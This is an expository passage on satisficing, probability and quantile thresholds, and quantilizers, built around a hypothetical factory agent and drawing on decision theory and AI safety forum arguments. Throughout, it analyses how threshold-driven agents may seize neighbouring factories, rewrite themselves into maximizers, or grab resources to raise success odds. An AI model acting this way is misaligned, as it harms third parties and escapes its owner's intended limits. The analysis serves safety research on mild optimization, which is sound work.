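Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied such problems in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). They proved that when each bet is unfavourable in this way, no strategy gives a better chance than bold play, in which the gambler stakes everything he has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. With 15 units, for example, he would stake 5.

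Someone who wanted to maximize expected money would not bet in this casino. Bold betting is best here because the gambler has a target and the odds are bad. If the gambler won each bet with probability 0.6 instead, small bets would be better for the same objective, because staking everything would succeed with probability 0.6, while betting one unit at a time would succeed with probability 0.983.

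Managers may face the gambler's problem when their company's market valuation becomes an aspiration level for them. Diecidue, van de Ven and Weitzel argue in *Shareholders' expectations, aspiration levels, and mergers* that managers may then be tempted into riskier mergers to meet that level, even when other investments have a higher expected value.

The factory agent would behave similarly if its owner asked for 12 widgets and the seizure were unavailable. Neither the small batch nor the normal batch could reach the target, so the agent would gamble on the untested process, even if that process worked only one time in a hundred. An agent has a strong reason to try extraordinary methods when a target looks modest but is just beyond what ordinary methods can reach.

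### Capping the utility

The forum post's capped utility, min(x, 10) for x widgets, looks gentler than the step function because it gives credit for coming close.

| Plan | Expected widgets | Expected utility with a cap of 10 | Chance of at least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Normal batch | 10.45 | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Gamble | 12 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Seizure | 999 | 9.99 | 0.999 |

The capped agent ranks the small batch far above the gamble, while the success-maximizing agent prefers the gamble. If these were the only two plans, the owner would probably be better off with the capped agent, since 9 widgets for certain are more useful to most owners than a 30% chance of 40. The capped agent can also be described as maximizing the probability of reaching a random target, because its utility function divided by 10 is the distribution function of a target uniformly distributed between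 0 and 10.

Both agents still seize the neighbours' factories, because doing so is more reliable than the normal batch. The other 990 widgets are of no use to either agent. The seizure raises the chance of success by only 0.049 and the capped utility by only 0.49 of a widget, but a maximizer takes the best plan however small its lead.

The small lead is useful if the designer can penalize drastic plans. A penalty of half a widget would make the capped agent prefer the normal batch, while the uncapped agent would need a penalty of more than 988 widgets. But the designer would have to identify the seizure, or whatever harm it does, to penalize it, and the cap doesn't help with that.

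A more reliable factory would not necessarily solve the problem either. If the normal batch were certain to yield 11 widgets, both agents would prefer it to the seizure, because the seizure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. But real production always has some chance of failing, so both agents will favour any plan that reduces that chance further, such as by stockpiling parts or taking control of the suppliers. An agent that accepted any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success would have no such incentive, though it could still pick the seizure.

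## Thresholds on expected utility and on the probability of success

If the normal batch is good enough, an agent with a threshold has no reason under its criterion to prefer the seizure, even though the seizure is slightly more likely to succeed. An agent that maximizes its chance of success would prefer the seizure because of that small difference.

### Two acceptance rules

Let L be a plan and X the uncertain number of widgets it yields. An agent with an expected-utility threshold t accepts L when

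EU(L) ≥ t

An agent with a probability threshold p accepts L when

P(X ≥ 10) ≥ p

With t = 10, the factory agent accepts every plan except the small batch. With p = 0.9, it also rejects the gamble.

A plan can meet the expected-utility threshold through a very unlikely success if that success is large enough. A plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 widgets would pass, since the average is 10, although the owner would almost certainly get nothing. That plan fails the probability threshold, but this threshold, like the step function, does not account for the size of any shortfall.

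The right threshold for an agent depends partly on how soon it needs the results. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, define both thresholds for an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. They give the example of an animal that needs a minimum amount of food each day and makes many small foraging choices. A high enough average reward is sufficient for this animal, because good and bad finds even out over the day. If each choice has to satisfy the agent on its own, it is more suitable to require a high probability of enough reward each time.

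In operations research, a probability threshold is called a chance constraint. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, developed the method for planning over time under uncertainty and illustrated it with an industrial example. Their later paper, Charnes and Cooper (1963), *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, shows that under certain conditions a planner can replace such a problem with one that contains no random quantities. The simplest case is a production line with normally distributed output, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A 0.9 chance of at least 10 widgets then amounts to

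μ ≥ 10 + 1.28σ

because a normal variable exceeds the point 1.28 standard deviations below its mean nine times in ten. A line with a standard deviation of 2 widgets has to average about 12.6, and one with a standard deviation of 1 has to average about 11.3. Rearranged, the condition requires (μ − 10)/σ to be at least 1.28. This is the ratio that Roy's investor maximizes, with a minimum in place of the maximization.

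A pure probability threshold has only a constraint, but a chance-constrained problem usually also has an objective, which picks one plan from those that meet the constraint. Charnes and Cooper consider three objectives: maximizing expected value, minimizing variance, and maximizing the probability of success, which they connect to Simon's satisficing. In the factory, with p = 0.9, maximizing expected value and maximizing the probability of success both select the seizure. Minimizing variance selects the normal batch, whose output has a standard deviation of about 2.4 widgets, compared with about 32 for the seizure.

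### Why neither rule maximizes expected utility

Both rules check whether the average of some quantity reaches a cutoff. For the expected-utility threshold, the quantity is the number of widgets and the cutoff is 10. For the probability threshold, the quantity is the step function with its step at 10, and the cutoff is 0.9. Reverdy and colleagues use this shared form to carry results from one kind of threshold to the other, so one proof covers both.

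Suppose some utility function w over numbers of widgets represented the expected-utility threshold. Acceptable plans would then have a higher expected w than unacceptable ones, and plans of the same grade would have an equal expected w. The normal batch is acceptable and the small batch is not, so

Ew(normal) > Ew(small)

Now suppose that each morning there is a 50% chance that the factory has no power, in which case it produces nothing. As with the earlier power cut, the chance of producing nothing adds the same term to both sides, so w must still rank the normal batch above the small one. But their means are now 5.225 and 4.5, both below 10, so the rule puts them in the same grade. Therefore no such w exists, and the rule violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom.

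The same coin example refutes the claim for the probability threshold. Without the coin, the chance of success is 0.95 for the normal batch and 0 for the small one, so only the normal batch meets the threshold of p = 0.9. With the coin, the chances are 0.475 and 0, so neither plan meets it.

An agent could treat some unacceptable plans as better than others, which handles the coin toss but not every case. Reverdy and colleagues measure regret as max(M − m, 0), the amount by which an option's mean reward m falls below the threshold M. By this measure, the normal batch is still better than the small one after the coin toss, because it falls short by 4.775 widgets instead of 5.5. But this version fails in a different example, where the chance of a power cut is 8%.

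| Plan | Mean | Mean with the power risk | Chance of success | Chance with the power risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 9 | 8.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal batch | 10.45 | 9.61 | 0.95 | 0.874 |
| Gamble | 12 | 11.04 | 0.30 | 0.276 |
| Seizure | 999 | 919 | 0.999 | 0.919 |

An agent with t = 10 regards the normal batch and the gamble as equally acceptable when there is no power risk, but accepts only the gamble when there is. Similarly, an agent with p = 0.9 is indifferent between the normal batch and the seizure without the risk, but accepts only the seizure with it. An expected-utility maximizer that was indifferent between two plans would remain indifferent if the risk were added.

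An agent that would have accepted a normal batch now has to seize the neighbouring factories, even though the power risk doesn't make the seizure more attractive relative to the normal batch. Ordinary plans tend to pass a threshold by small margins, so a little extra risk from any source can rule them out and leave the drastic ones.

The violation occurs because the rule applies its cutoff after averaging the utilities. An agent with t = 10 that ranks plans by their shortfall maximizes min(EU(L), 10). The capped utility discussed earlier caps each outcome's utility before averaging, so it fits the expected-utility formula. The gamble scores 10 if the agent caps the average, but only 3 if it caps each outcome's utility.

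### When information makes the agent worse off

Free information can't lower a maximizer's expected utility, since the maximizer can always ignore it. But it can make the result worse for a planner with a chance constraint. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example in which sample information has negative value and perfect information has an even lower value.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the factory now has a perfectly reliable production line, and its customer orders 10 widgets on 95% of days and 40 on the rest. The agent wants to make as few widgets as possible while having at least a 0.9 chance of filling the day's order. Without a forecast, it makes 10 every day, which is enough with probability 0.95. A perfect forecast would tell it which days bring large orders. On those days, a plan to make 10 has no chance of success, so it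 has to make 40, and its average output rises to

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 40 = 11.5

A partial forecast that identifies two in every five large orders in advance raises the average only to 10.6, because the chance of a large order on the remaining days is still about 3%. By the agent's objective, the partial forecast is worth −0.6 widgets and the perfect forecast −1.5.

The constraint had allowed the agent to disappoint every customer with a large order, as long as it didn't know when they were coming. The agent could recover its old average by committing in advance to ignore the forecast. The customers are better off with the forecast, but filling 100% of orders instead of 95% adds nothing to the agent's objective.

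*A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* reports that Blau then raised philosophical objections based on the contrast with Bayesian decision analysis. The argument over whether chance-constrained problems are equivalent to utility maximization lasted for years. *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (Nau, 1987) uses a numerical example to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

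### What a threshold leaves open

A threshold without a selection rule leaves the agent's behaviour undefined. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in a forum post from March 2015, according to GreaterWrong's *Satisficer* index. The agent in his example needs an expected utility of at least 0.5. Its utility grows with the square of the number of paperclips it builds, apart from some bizarre bonuses that begin after 10¹⁰⁰ paperclips. In one minute, it will be able to press a button that makes a single paperclip, which is enough to meet the threshold.

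Armstrong then lists other things the agent could do in the meantime. It could rewrite itself as a dedicated button presser, or as a maximizer of almost anything, as long as the maximizer would press the button. It could send out another agent to turn the universe into cream cheese, then press the button. It could write enormous Harry Potter fan fiction and force people on Reddit to invent creative ways of pressing the button. All of these satisfy the threshold. The definition doesn't require the agent to do only the minimum needed, although people imagine satisficers that way, so a designer who wants this behavior has to add that requirement.

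Giving the agent a bounded utility function settles what it does, but makes it a maximizer again. People often propose this because they think the agent has the wrong utility function, since utility should level off after the first paperclip if one is enough. In the factory example, an agent that maximizes this bounded function chooses the seizure. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives an extreme case, in which an AI that only wants at least one car painted pink will use all the energy it can get if more energy always makes success slightly more likely.

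Another response is to let the agent value saving effort. Fan fiction takes time, so an agent that dislikes work would press the button and stop. But the restraint now comes from the agent's dislike of work, and it is only as reliable as the measure of effort. If a very capable agent found it easier to take over a finished stock of widgets than to run a production line, it would prefer to take over the stock.

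A probability threshold at least allows an agent to stop. IEET, a technology-ethics institute, summarizes an argument from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book in which an AI is told to make a number of paperclips within some range. The AI can never be certain it has made enough, so it may keep making more, or build a huge computer to look for obscure ways in which it might have failed. If the AI only needs a 95% chance of success, it doesn't need to do either.

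Reverdy and colleagues find a similar contrast in learning problems. An agent that must be certain its chosen option meets the threshold never stops exploring, and its total regret grows at least logarithmically with time, but an agent that accepts a fixed confidence level below certainty can stop exploring after a finite time, and its total regret can remain bounded.

A threshold permits an agent to stop optimizing but does not require it to use ordinary methods. Bostrom objects that under the 95% rule, nothing guarantees the AI will reach 95% in a way people would find natural. Arbital adds that at many steps in an agent's reasoning, picking the top-ranked option is as easy as picking a random good one.

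Designers sometimes have the agent maximize when it chooses among actions that meet the threshold. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives a standard version of satisficing for learning agents: if any action has a mean reward above the aspiration level, the agent takes the action with the highest mean, and otherwise it chooses at random. In the factory, where the agent knows all the means, this rule always leads to the seizure. An agent that learns by trial might be less likely to choose the seizure, since an action it has never tried has no record of high rewards. Armstrong argued in 2011 that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may become a maximizer, because that is an easy way to meet its threshold.

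### Bands with an upper limit

An agent with a threshold of 10 widgets can still make 999, and an obvious remedy is to add an upper limit. *not all non maximisers become maximisers* presents Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer, an agent that tries to keep its expected utility between a lower bound q and an upper bound r. It generally won't turn itself into a maximizer, since that might take its expected utility above r, or into a minimizer, since that might take it below q.

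Without uncertainty, this agent is easy to describe as a maximizer. Every policy leads to a definite utility, so the agent can maximize a function that is 1 between q and r and 0 elsewhere. In Armstrong's example with uncertainty, the agent receives two numbers, x and y, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and picks one, which becomes its utility.

If the band is a narrow interval around 1/2, the agent can simply pick at random. If it is around 2/3, the agent should always take the higher number, because the higher of two such draws averages 2/3. For a band in between, Armstrong proposes a mixed policy: take the higher number if both are above 1/2, and otherwise pick at random. The average utility of this policy is

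¼ × 5/6 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ = 25/48

The terms of the total cover the cases where both numbers are above 1/2, where only one is, and where neither is. Armstrong's post gives an average of 1/3 for the first case and a total of 19/48. But the higher of two draws from the upper half averages 5/6, which makes the total 25/48. The example works if the band is placed around that corrected total.

The post states that no natural utility function corresponds to this policy, and a short argument supports this. Suppose the agent maximized some function w of the number it gets, and picked at random when, and only when, two numbers were equally good. It picks at random between 0.9 and 0.4, and also between 0.8 and 0.4, so w(0.9), w(0.8) and w(0.4) must all be equal. But it always takes 0.9 over 0.8, so w(0.9) must be higher than w(0.8). If the agent could instead break ties in any way, a constant function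 would permit this policy, but it would also permit every other policy.

An agent with a target band may also need to randomize, which a maximizer never needs to do. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities with which an agent picks its options, so, as *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) notes, some deterministic policy is always optimal. If the factory owner asks for a mean between 11 and 11.5, no single plan meets the request, but tossing a coin to choose between the normal batch and the gamble gives a mean of 11.225.

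The coin toss can also take an agent out of an acceptable region. Suppose the owner accepts a mean from 10 to 11 or from 12 to 13, but nothing in between. The normal batch and the gamble are each acceptable, but the coin toss between them is not. An agent that expected news to lead it to choose one plan or the other might then prefer not to hear it. Armstrong observes that this can't happen if the agent can rewrite itself beforehand, because it could make itself ignore the information.

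*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) turns bands into a planning algorithm for agents that act over many steps. The algorithm can handle several criteria at once. With only one, the agent must keep its expected total within an interval. At each step, it picks an action by any rule the designer chooses. If that action would take the expected total out of the interval, the agent randomizes between it and a "counteracting" action on the other side, giving the first action as much probability as the interval allows.

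A satisficer is the special case in which the upper end of the interval is the highest total the agent can achieve. The algorithm may shrink the interval as the agent proceeds, so an agent that starts as a satisficer can later have an upper limit below the maximum. The agent then avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer does.

In the factory, a band from 10 to 11 excludes the seizure as a plan to carry out every time. It does not exclude carrying it out occasionally. Suppose the agent seizes the neighbouring factories with probability 10.5/999, or about 1.05%, and otherwise leaves the factory idle. Its expected output is

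(10.5/999) × 999 = 10.5

which is in the middle of the band. The owner gets nothing on about 99 days in 100, and the neighbours face a seizure about ten times as likely as under the human manager, who chooses it once in a thousand. An agent using the algorithm of Dima and colleagues could arrive at much the same mixture if its free choice fell on the seizure and its counteracting action was to do nothing.

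Dima and colleagues suggest that an agent could also favour actions that keep the variance of the total low. That would count heavily against this mixture, whose output has a standard deviation of about 102 widgets. But a more careful seizure could have low variance too. Suppose the agent could take over the neighbouring factories, run them just long enough to make 11 widgets, and succeed with probability 0.999. The mean would be 10.989, inside the band, and the standard deviation would be about 0.35, compared with 2.4 for the normal batch. An upper limit on the number of widgets doesn't restrict how the agent makes them, which is what the neighbours care about.

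## Absolute, relative and quantile thresholds

The thresholds on expected utility discussed so far were fixed numbers, such as a mean of 10 widgets. A designer who doesn't know which number to pick could instead set the threshold by comparing the available plans, for example by requiring a plan nearly as good as the best one. This usually guarantees that some plan is acceptable, but it ties the threshold to the most productive plan available, which in the factory example is the seizure.

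### Four ways to set the bar

Let M be the highest expected utility among the available plans. A plan L could be acceptable when it meets any one of these conditions:

- Fixed level: EU(L) ≥ t.
- Distance from the best: EU(L) ≥ M − ε, for some positive number ε. Such a plan is "ε-optimal".
- Fraction of the best: EU(L) ≥ cM, for some c between 0 and 1.
- Rank: L is among the k plans with the highest expected utility, or in the top half or top tenth of the list.

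An agent with a fixed level can judge each plan on its own. With a rank threshold, it has to compare a plan with all the others, though it needs only their order. The other two rules require M or an upper bound on it. Suppose the seizure is unavailable and the agent can prove that no remaining plan averages more than 13 widgets. If ε is 2, it can accept the gamble, which averages 12, without evaluating any other plan. But it can't yet accept the normal batch, which averages 10.45, because it doesn't know that the true maximum is only 12.

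With a fixed level, the acceptable set is empty whenever every plan falls short. A distance threshold always leaves something acceptable if M is finite, because some plan comes within ε of M even if none reaches it. A fraction threshold can leave nothing acceptable when utilities are negative. If the best plan has a utility of −10, 90% of that is −9, which no plan reaches. A rank threshold, such as the top two, always leaves something acceptable in a finite list, but leaves nothing if every plan has a better one.

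In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka (2014) distinguishes "absolute-level" satisficing, which aims for a fixed level, from "comparative" satisficing, which aims to come close to the best, and shows that either can be the more demanding. If a situation is already above the fixed level, the absolute rule asks for no improvement, while the comparative rule still asks for a reasonable share of the largest improvement possible. If the situation is far below the level and the agent cannot raise it that far, the absolute rule requires the agent to do everything it can, so a satisficer behaves like a maximizer. For example, a factory agent that followed this rule with a threshold of 20, and could not seize the neighbours' plants, would gamble.

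Different rules seem reasonable for different goods. Hurka rejects the comparative rule for pleasure and pain, because it would let someone who could end another person's intense pain without any sacrifice relieve only part of it. He finds a fixed level attractive for these goods, since nobody has a duty to fetch a snack for a person who is already content. He finds it much less attractive for achievement, because someone with Bach's talent could pass any ordinary threshold with a small effort and would then have no duty to develop that talent further.

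### Rescaling, adding and duplicating options

The four rules give different results in the factory, both with and without the seizure. The last column shows the results without the seizure after the designer adds 1,000 to every utility.

| Rule | With the seizure | Without the seizure | Without it, 1,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 10 | Normal batch, gamble, seizure | Normal batch, gamble | All three plans |
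| Within 2 of the best mean | Seizure | Normal batch, gamble | Normal batch, gamble |
| At least 90% of the best mean | Seizure | Gamble | All three plans |
| Top two plans | Gamble, seizure | Normal batch, gamble | Normal batch, gamble |

Adding 1,000 to every utility leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, because the zero point of utility is arbitrary, but it changes which plans pass the 90% rule. Without the seizure, the original cutoff is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which only the gamble reaches. After the addition, the three means are 1,009, 1,010.45 and 1,012, the cutoff is 0.9 × 1,012 = 910.8, and every plan passes.

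The change also affects the fixed level, but the designer can correct for it by raising the threshold from 10 to 1,010. In general, if the new utility is au + b with a > 0, a threshold t becomes at + b and a distance ε becomes aε. A fraction c needs no correction for multiplication by a, but no single new value of c corrects for adding b in every decision. Neither change affects rank, so a threshold based on rank needs no correction.

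Hurka's comparative rule suggests a repair for the fraction, since it measures improvement over the present situation. If B is the expected utility of leaving things as they are, the rule becomes

EU(L) ≥ B + c(M − B)

An idle factory makes no widgets, so B is 0 and the cutoff is 10.8 as before. After the designer adds 1,000 to everything, B is 1,000 and the cutoff is 1,010.8, and again only the gamble reaches it. The repair depends on an agreed baseline. If the factory would otherwise run a normal batch instead of standing idle, B is higher and the cutoff for the same plans rises to about 11.8.

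For the neighbours, the most important test is how each threshold responds to an added option. With a fixed level, whether a normal batch qualifies doesn't depend on whether the seizure is available. Adding the seizure raises M from 12 to 999, so the distance and fraction rules disqualify every ordinary plan. The more productive the drastic plan, the further the others fall short under these rules, so an agent told to do "nearly as well as possible" has fewer alternatives to it than an agent told to average 10.

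For the same reason, ε-optimality is equivalent to a fixed threshold within one decision but not across several. In a single decision, setting ε = M − t gives the same acceptable set, provided t is no higher than M. A threshold of 10 corresponds to an ε of 2 on a day when the seizure is unavailable and 989 on a day when it is available. When the seizure is available, an agent that kept ε at 2 would accept nothing else. When it is unavailable, an agent that kept ε at 989 would accept anything, including leaving the factory idle.

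Adding a poor plan can also change which plans the agent accepts, but only when it accepts a fraction of the list. The top half of the four factory plans contains the gamble and the seizure. If the designer adds two useless plans, such as leaving the factory idle and repainting the machines, the top half of the six plans also includes the normal batch.

Duplicating a plan does not affect the first three rules, because a copy passes whenever the original does, but it can change which plans pass a rank threshold. If the seizure could begin at nine or ten o'clock with the same results, and the agent listed these as two plans, they would fill the top two places and push out the gamble. Counting plans with equal means as one would deal with exact copies, but a slightly smaller seizure would still take its own place. Rank therefore depends on how finely someone divides the agent's possible conduct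 into options. Quantilizers avoid this problem because they measure the top fraction by probability under the reference distribution, so splitting a plan in two also splits its probability.

### Quantiles of outcomes

"Quantile" can refer to a rank among options, as in the top quarter of plans. It can also refer to a point in the distribution of one plan's results, which exists even if no other plan is available. For a probability τ, the τ-quantile of an uncertain quantity X is

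Q_τ(X) = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ τ

The median is the 0.5-quantile. The gamble has a mean of 12 widgets but a median of 0, because it yields nothing 70% of the time.

Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, studied an agent that chooses the option whose utility has the highest τ-quantile, for some fixed τ. He thought the model was new, although Kataoka's rule for investors is very similar. Manski wanted a theory of choice that uses only the order of outcomes and not the distances between them. Quantiles allow this because, for any continuous and strictly increasing function m,

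Q_τ(m(X)) = m(Q_τ(X))

Taking the square root of every utility, for instance, keeps plans ranked by median utility in the same order, because each median is replaced by its square root. But it can reorder plans ranked by expected utility. The gamble has the second-highest mean number of widgets but the lowest mean square root, about 1.9 compared with 3 for the small batch. So a rank threshold on expected utility selects the same plans after a change of zero point or unit, but not after every change that preserves the order of outcomes.

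A quantile maximizer's attitude to risk depends only on τ. In the factory, it chooses as follows.

| Value of τ | With the seizure | Without the seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.001 | Small batch | Small batch |
| Above 0.001, up to 0.05 | Seizure | Small batch |
| Above 0.05, up to 0.70 | Seizure | Normal batch |
| Above 0.70 | Seizure | Gamble |

The agent becomes bolder as τ increases. Unlike the widget maximizer, a median maximizer would seize the neighbouring factories only if the attempt worked more than half the time. This gives some protection against unlikely schemes with enormous payoffs, but none against the seizure in the example, which almost always succeeds and has a median of 1,000 widgets.

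The agent can also be too indifferent. Suppose a backup machine makes 5 widgets whenever a normal batch fails. The plan with the backup is never worse and sometimes better, but both plans have a median of 11, so a median maximizer is indifferent between them. Manski proves that a quantile maximizer never strictly prefers the dominated plan in such a case, and proposes breaking ties by comparing further features of the two distributions in a fixed order.

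An investor who maximizes a quantile shows another odd pattern. If she puts a share w of her money in a risky asset with return X and the rest in a safe one with return r, the τ-quantile of her total return is

w Q_τ(X) + (1 − w) r

This is linear in w, so she does best by putting everything in the asset with the larger value, Q_τ(X) or r. *Portfolio Selection in Quantile Decision Models* (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2022) derives this all-or-nothing result and finds that she may still diversify between two risky assets, particularly when τ is low. It also reports an earlier experiment in which quantile preferences described between 30% and 50% of participants better than expected utility did.

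### Rostek's axioms

Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, works out which preferences belong to a quantile maximizer. As in Savage's theory, the agent chooses between acts, which assign an outcome to every possible state of the world. Her five axioms are, in outline:

- Ordering: the agent's preferences rank all acts consistently.
- Pivotal monotonicity: every act has a pivotal event. Improving the outcome on that event improves the act. Changing the other outcomes makes no difference, as long as the better ones stay at least as good as the pivotal outcome and the worse ones no better than it.
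- Comparative probability: if the agent would rather have the better of two prizes on event E than on event F, changing what happens outside both events never makes it strictly prefer the opposite.
- Non-degeneracy: the agent strictly prefers some act to another.
- Event continuity: the agent can divide the states into events so small that adding any one of them to a two-prize bet does not overturn a strict preference.

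Pivotal monotonicity is the property that most distinguishes this agent from an expected-utility maximizer. For a median maximizer, the gamble's pivotal event is failure, which yields nothing, so raising the prize for success from 40 widgets to 4 million does not make the gamble more attractive. The normal batch's pivotal event is success, so an extra widget in that event does make the batch more attractive.

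Rostek proves that, given a mild condition on the set of outcomes, preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when a unique τ from 0 to 1 represents them. If τ is neither 0 nor 1, the preferences also determine a unique set of probabilities.

When τ is 0, the agent follows an older rule, maximin, and chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is best. When τ is 1, it follows another older rule, maximax, and chooses the option whose best possible outcome is best. Under both rules, the probability of an outcome doesn't matter as long as the outcome is possible. In the factory, a maximin agent chooses the small batch and a maximax agent chooses the seizure, and both would do so even if the seizure succeeded only one time in a million. Simon's requirement that every possible outcome be satisfactory sets a threshold on the value of the worst outcome, which is the quantity a maximin agent maximizes.

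For τ between the limits, the agent maximizes a definite quantity, but not expected utility. Suppose the seizure is unavailable. A median maximizer then prefers the normal batch, with a median of 11, to the small one, with a median of 9. If we add a 48% chance of a power cut, the chance of making nothing becomes 50.6% for the normal batch and 48% for the small one. The medians are now 0 and 9, so the preference reverses, which violates the independence axiom. De Castro, Galvao and Nunes (2024), in *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences*, show that quantile preferences cannot in general be represented as expected utility, even with specially chosen beliefs.

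### A threshold on a quantile

An agent could also accept any plan whose τ-quantile reaches a target, without looking for the highest. This is almost the same as a probability threshold. By the definition of a quantile, Q_τ(X) ≤ x exactly when P(X ≤ x) ≥ τ. Negating both sides gives

Q_τ(X) > x exactly when P(X > x) > 1 − τ

Because the factory makes whole widgets, requiring the 0.1-quantile to be at least 10 is the same as requiring more than a 0.9 chance of making at least 10. The normal batch and the seizure both pass, as they do under a probability threshold of 0.9.

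The two rules can differ only when a plan's chance of success exactly equals the required probability. The normal batch succeeds with probability 0.95, so it meets a probability threshold of 0.95. But it yields nothing with probability exactly 0.05, so its 0.05-quantile is 0 and it fails the matching quantile threshold. If τ is slightly above 0.05, the batch meets both thresholds.

A quantile maximizer maximizes the number of widgets it can achieve with a fixed probability. An agent that maximizes its chance of success does so for a fixed number of widgets. Manski studied both. A threshold on a quantile fixes both the probability and the number.

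### Quantiles over time

Planning over several steps is difficult because the median of a set of medians may not be the overall median. Suppose a factory can make widgets only if a delivery of parts arrives, which happens with probability 0.6. Once the parts arrive, the agent can either make 5 widgets for certain or try a process that makes 10 with probability 0.6 and none otherwise.

Before the delivery, the safe plan has an overall median of 5. The risky plan yields 10 with probability 0.36, so its median is 0. After the delivery, the risky process has a median of 10 and the safe one a median of 5. An agent that recalculates and maximizes the median at each point would choose the safe process before the delivery and switch to the risky one after it.

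De Castro and Galvao (2019), in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, avoid this by building the value of a plan backwards from its later stages. At each step, the agent maximizes

U(now) + β Q_τ(value from the next step on)

where U is the utility of what it consumes now and β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The preferences are time-consistent because the agent uses the same τ, strictly between 0 and 1, at every step and applies it to the value of continuing, not to the distribution of final totals. De Castro, Galvao and Nunes extend the model to cases where chance as well as choice affects the next state. They assume that random shocks follow a Markov process, meaning that the next shock's probabilities depend only on the current one, and that these probabilities don't change over time.

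This model is useful to economists because it separates how much risk a person will take from how willing she is to postpone consumption. The parameter τ determines the first and U determines only the second, whereas in the standard version, which uses an average instead of a quantile, the curvature of U determines both. Liu, de Castro and Galvao (2026) estimate the two separately in a model of households that save in several assets.

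In the delivery example, the recursive agent values the arrival of the parts at 10, the median of the risky process, so it plans from the start to use that process and keeps to the plan. It makes nothing 64% of the time, although the cautious plan has a higher median for the whole day.

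## Choosing the first acceptable option found

The threshold rules so far have mostly assumed an agent with all its plans in front of it. Simon's satisficer instead considers plans one at a time and takes the first that passes. A comment on *Defining a limited satisficer*, a forum post about controlling AI systems, lists what a complete description of such an agent has to include:

- a function u that scores any option
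- a threshold t
- a proposal sequence x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, which is the order in which the agent considers options

The agent calculates u(x₁) and stops if the score is at least t. Otherwise it goes on to x₂. Anyone who knows all three parts can work out what the agent will choose, but u and t alone may not be enough, as the factory example showed.

### Drawing plans from the reference distribution

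The proposal sequence can involve chance. Suppose the factory agent draws each plan independently from the reference distribution, as if it asked one human manager after another what to do today. Let S be the acceptable set and P(S) its total reference probability. The agent ends up with an acceptable plan x if it draws x first, or draws one unacceptable plan and then x, and so on:

P(choose x) = P(x) + (1 − P(S))P(x) + (1 − P(S))²P(x) + … = P(x)/P(S)

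The choice therefore follows the reference distribution restricted to the acceptable set. The search takes 1/P(S) draws on average.

With a threshold of 10 on expected utility, P(S) is 0.60 + 0.099 + 0.001 = 0.70, so the agent needs 1.43 draws on average.

| Plan | Reference probability | Random draws, t = 10 | Random draws, t = 100 | Best plan first, either threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
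| Normal batch | 0.60 | 0.857 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | 0.099 | 0.141 | 0 | 0 |
| Seizure | 0.001 | 0.0014 | 1 | 1 |

With t = 10, the agent seizes the neighbouring factories about 0.14% of the time, 1.43 times as often as the human manager. No plan's probability rises by more than that factor, so the designer doesn't need to know which plans are dangerous, but must trust the reference distribution and choose a threshold that ordinary plans can meet. With t = 100, only the seizure passes, so the agent always chooses it, after 1,000 draws on average. If the agent never redrew rejected plans, it would need at most four draws but would still choose the seizure.

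Limiting the number of draws would help more. An agent that made at most ten draws, and reported back if none was acceptable, would find the seizure only about 1% of the time with t = 100.

If the agent instead considers the plans with the highest expected utility first, it seizes the factories at once under either threshold. Planning programs often use heuristics to consider promising plans early, so their search may be more like this one than like a line of managers.

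### Putting the least disruptive plans first

A designer could also choose the order deliberately. The same comment calls a satisficer "well-behaved" if it considers options in ascending order of effort and harmful side effects. An agent keeping a room at the right brightness would then consider adjusting the curtains long before launching a satellite to block the sun. The factory table lists the plans in roughly this order, so an agent that works down the table stops at the normal batch.

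If n(x) measures effort and side effects, this agent solves an optimization problem: minimize n(x) subject to u(x) ≥ t. Sorting every option exactly would also take a lot of computation, which satisficing was supposed to avoid, so the comment suggests an order in which n only generally increases. But then a harmful plan may occasionally come early in the order.

Effort alone is no better at separating safe plans from harmful ones here than it was for the agent that dislikes work. Another comment on the post describes a plan to make ten paperclips that takes about as much effort as one that also kills everyone, so the agent may take whichever plan its search finds first. The search order has to reflect harm directly, and a designer who can measure harm well enough to sort plans by it has already solved much of the problem.

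### When a threshold is the best way to stop

Stopping at the first acceptable option can also be exactly what a maximizer should do. Suppose a seller receives offers one at a time, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and pays a cost c for each one. If the best offer so far is z, another look improves on it only when the new offer is higher, so the expected improvement is

∫ from z to 1 of (x − z) dx = (1 − z)²/2

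The seller should continue while this is more than c and stop once it is less. The two are equal at

z* = 1 − √(2c)

If c is 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. One offer in five reaches it, so the seller needs five looks on average. The accepted offer averages 0.9 and the looks cost an average of 0.1 in total, leaving 0.8. This equals the threshold because a seller offered exactly the threshold is indifferent between accepting and continuing.

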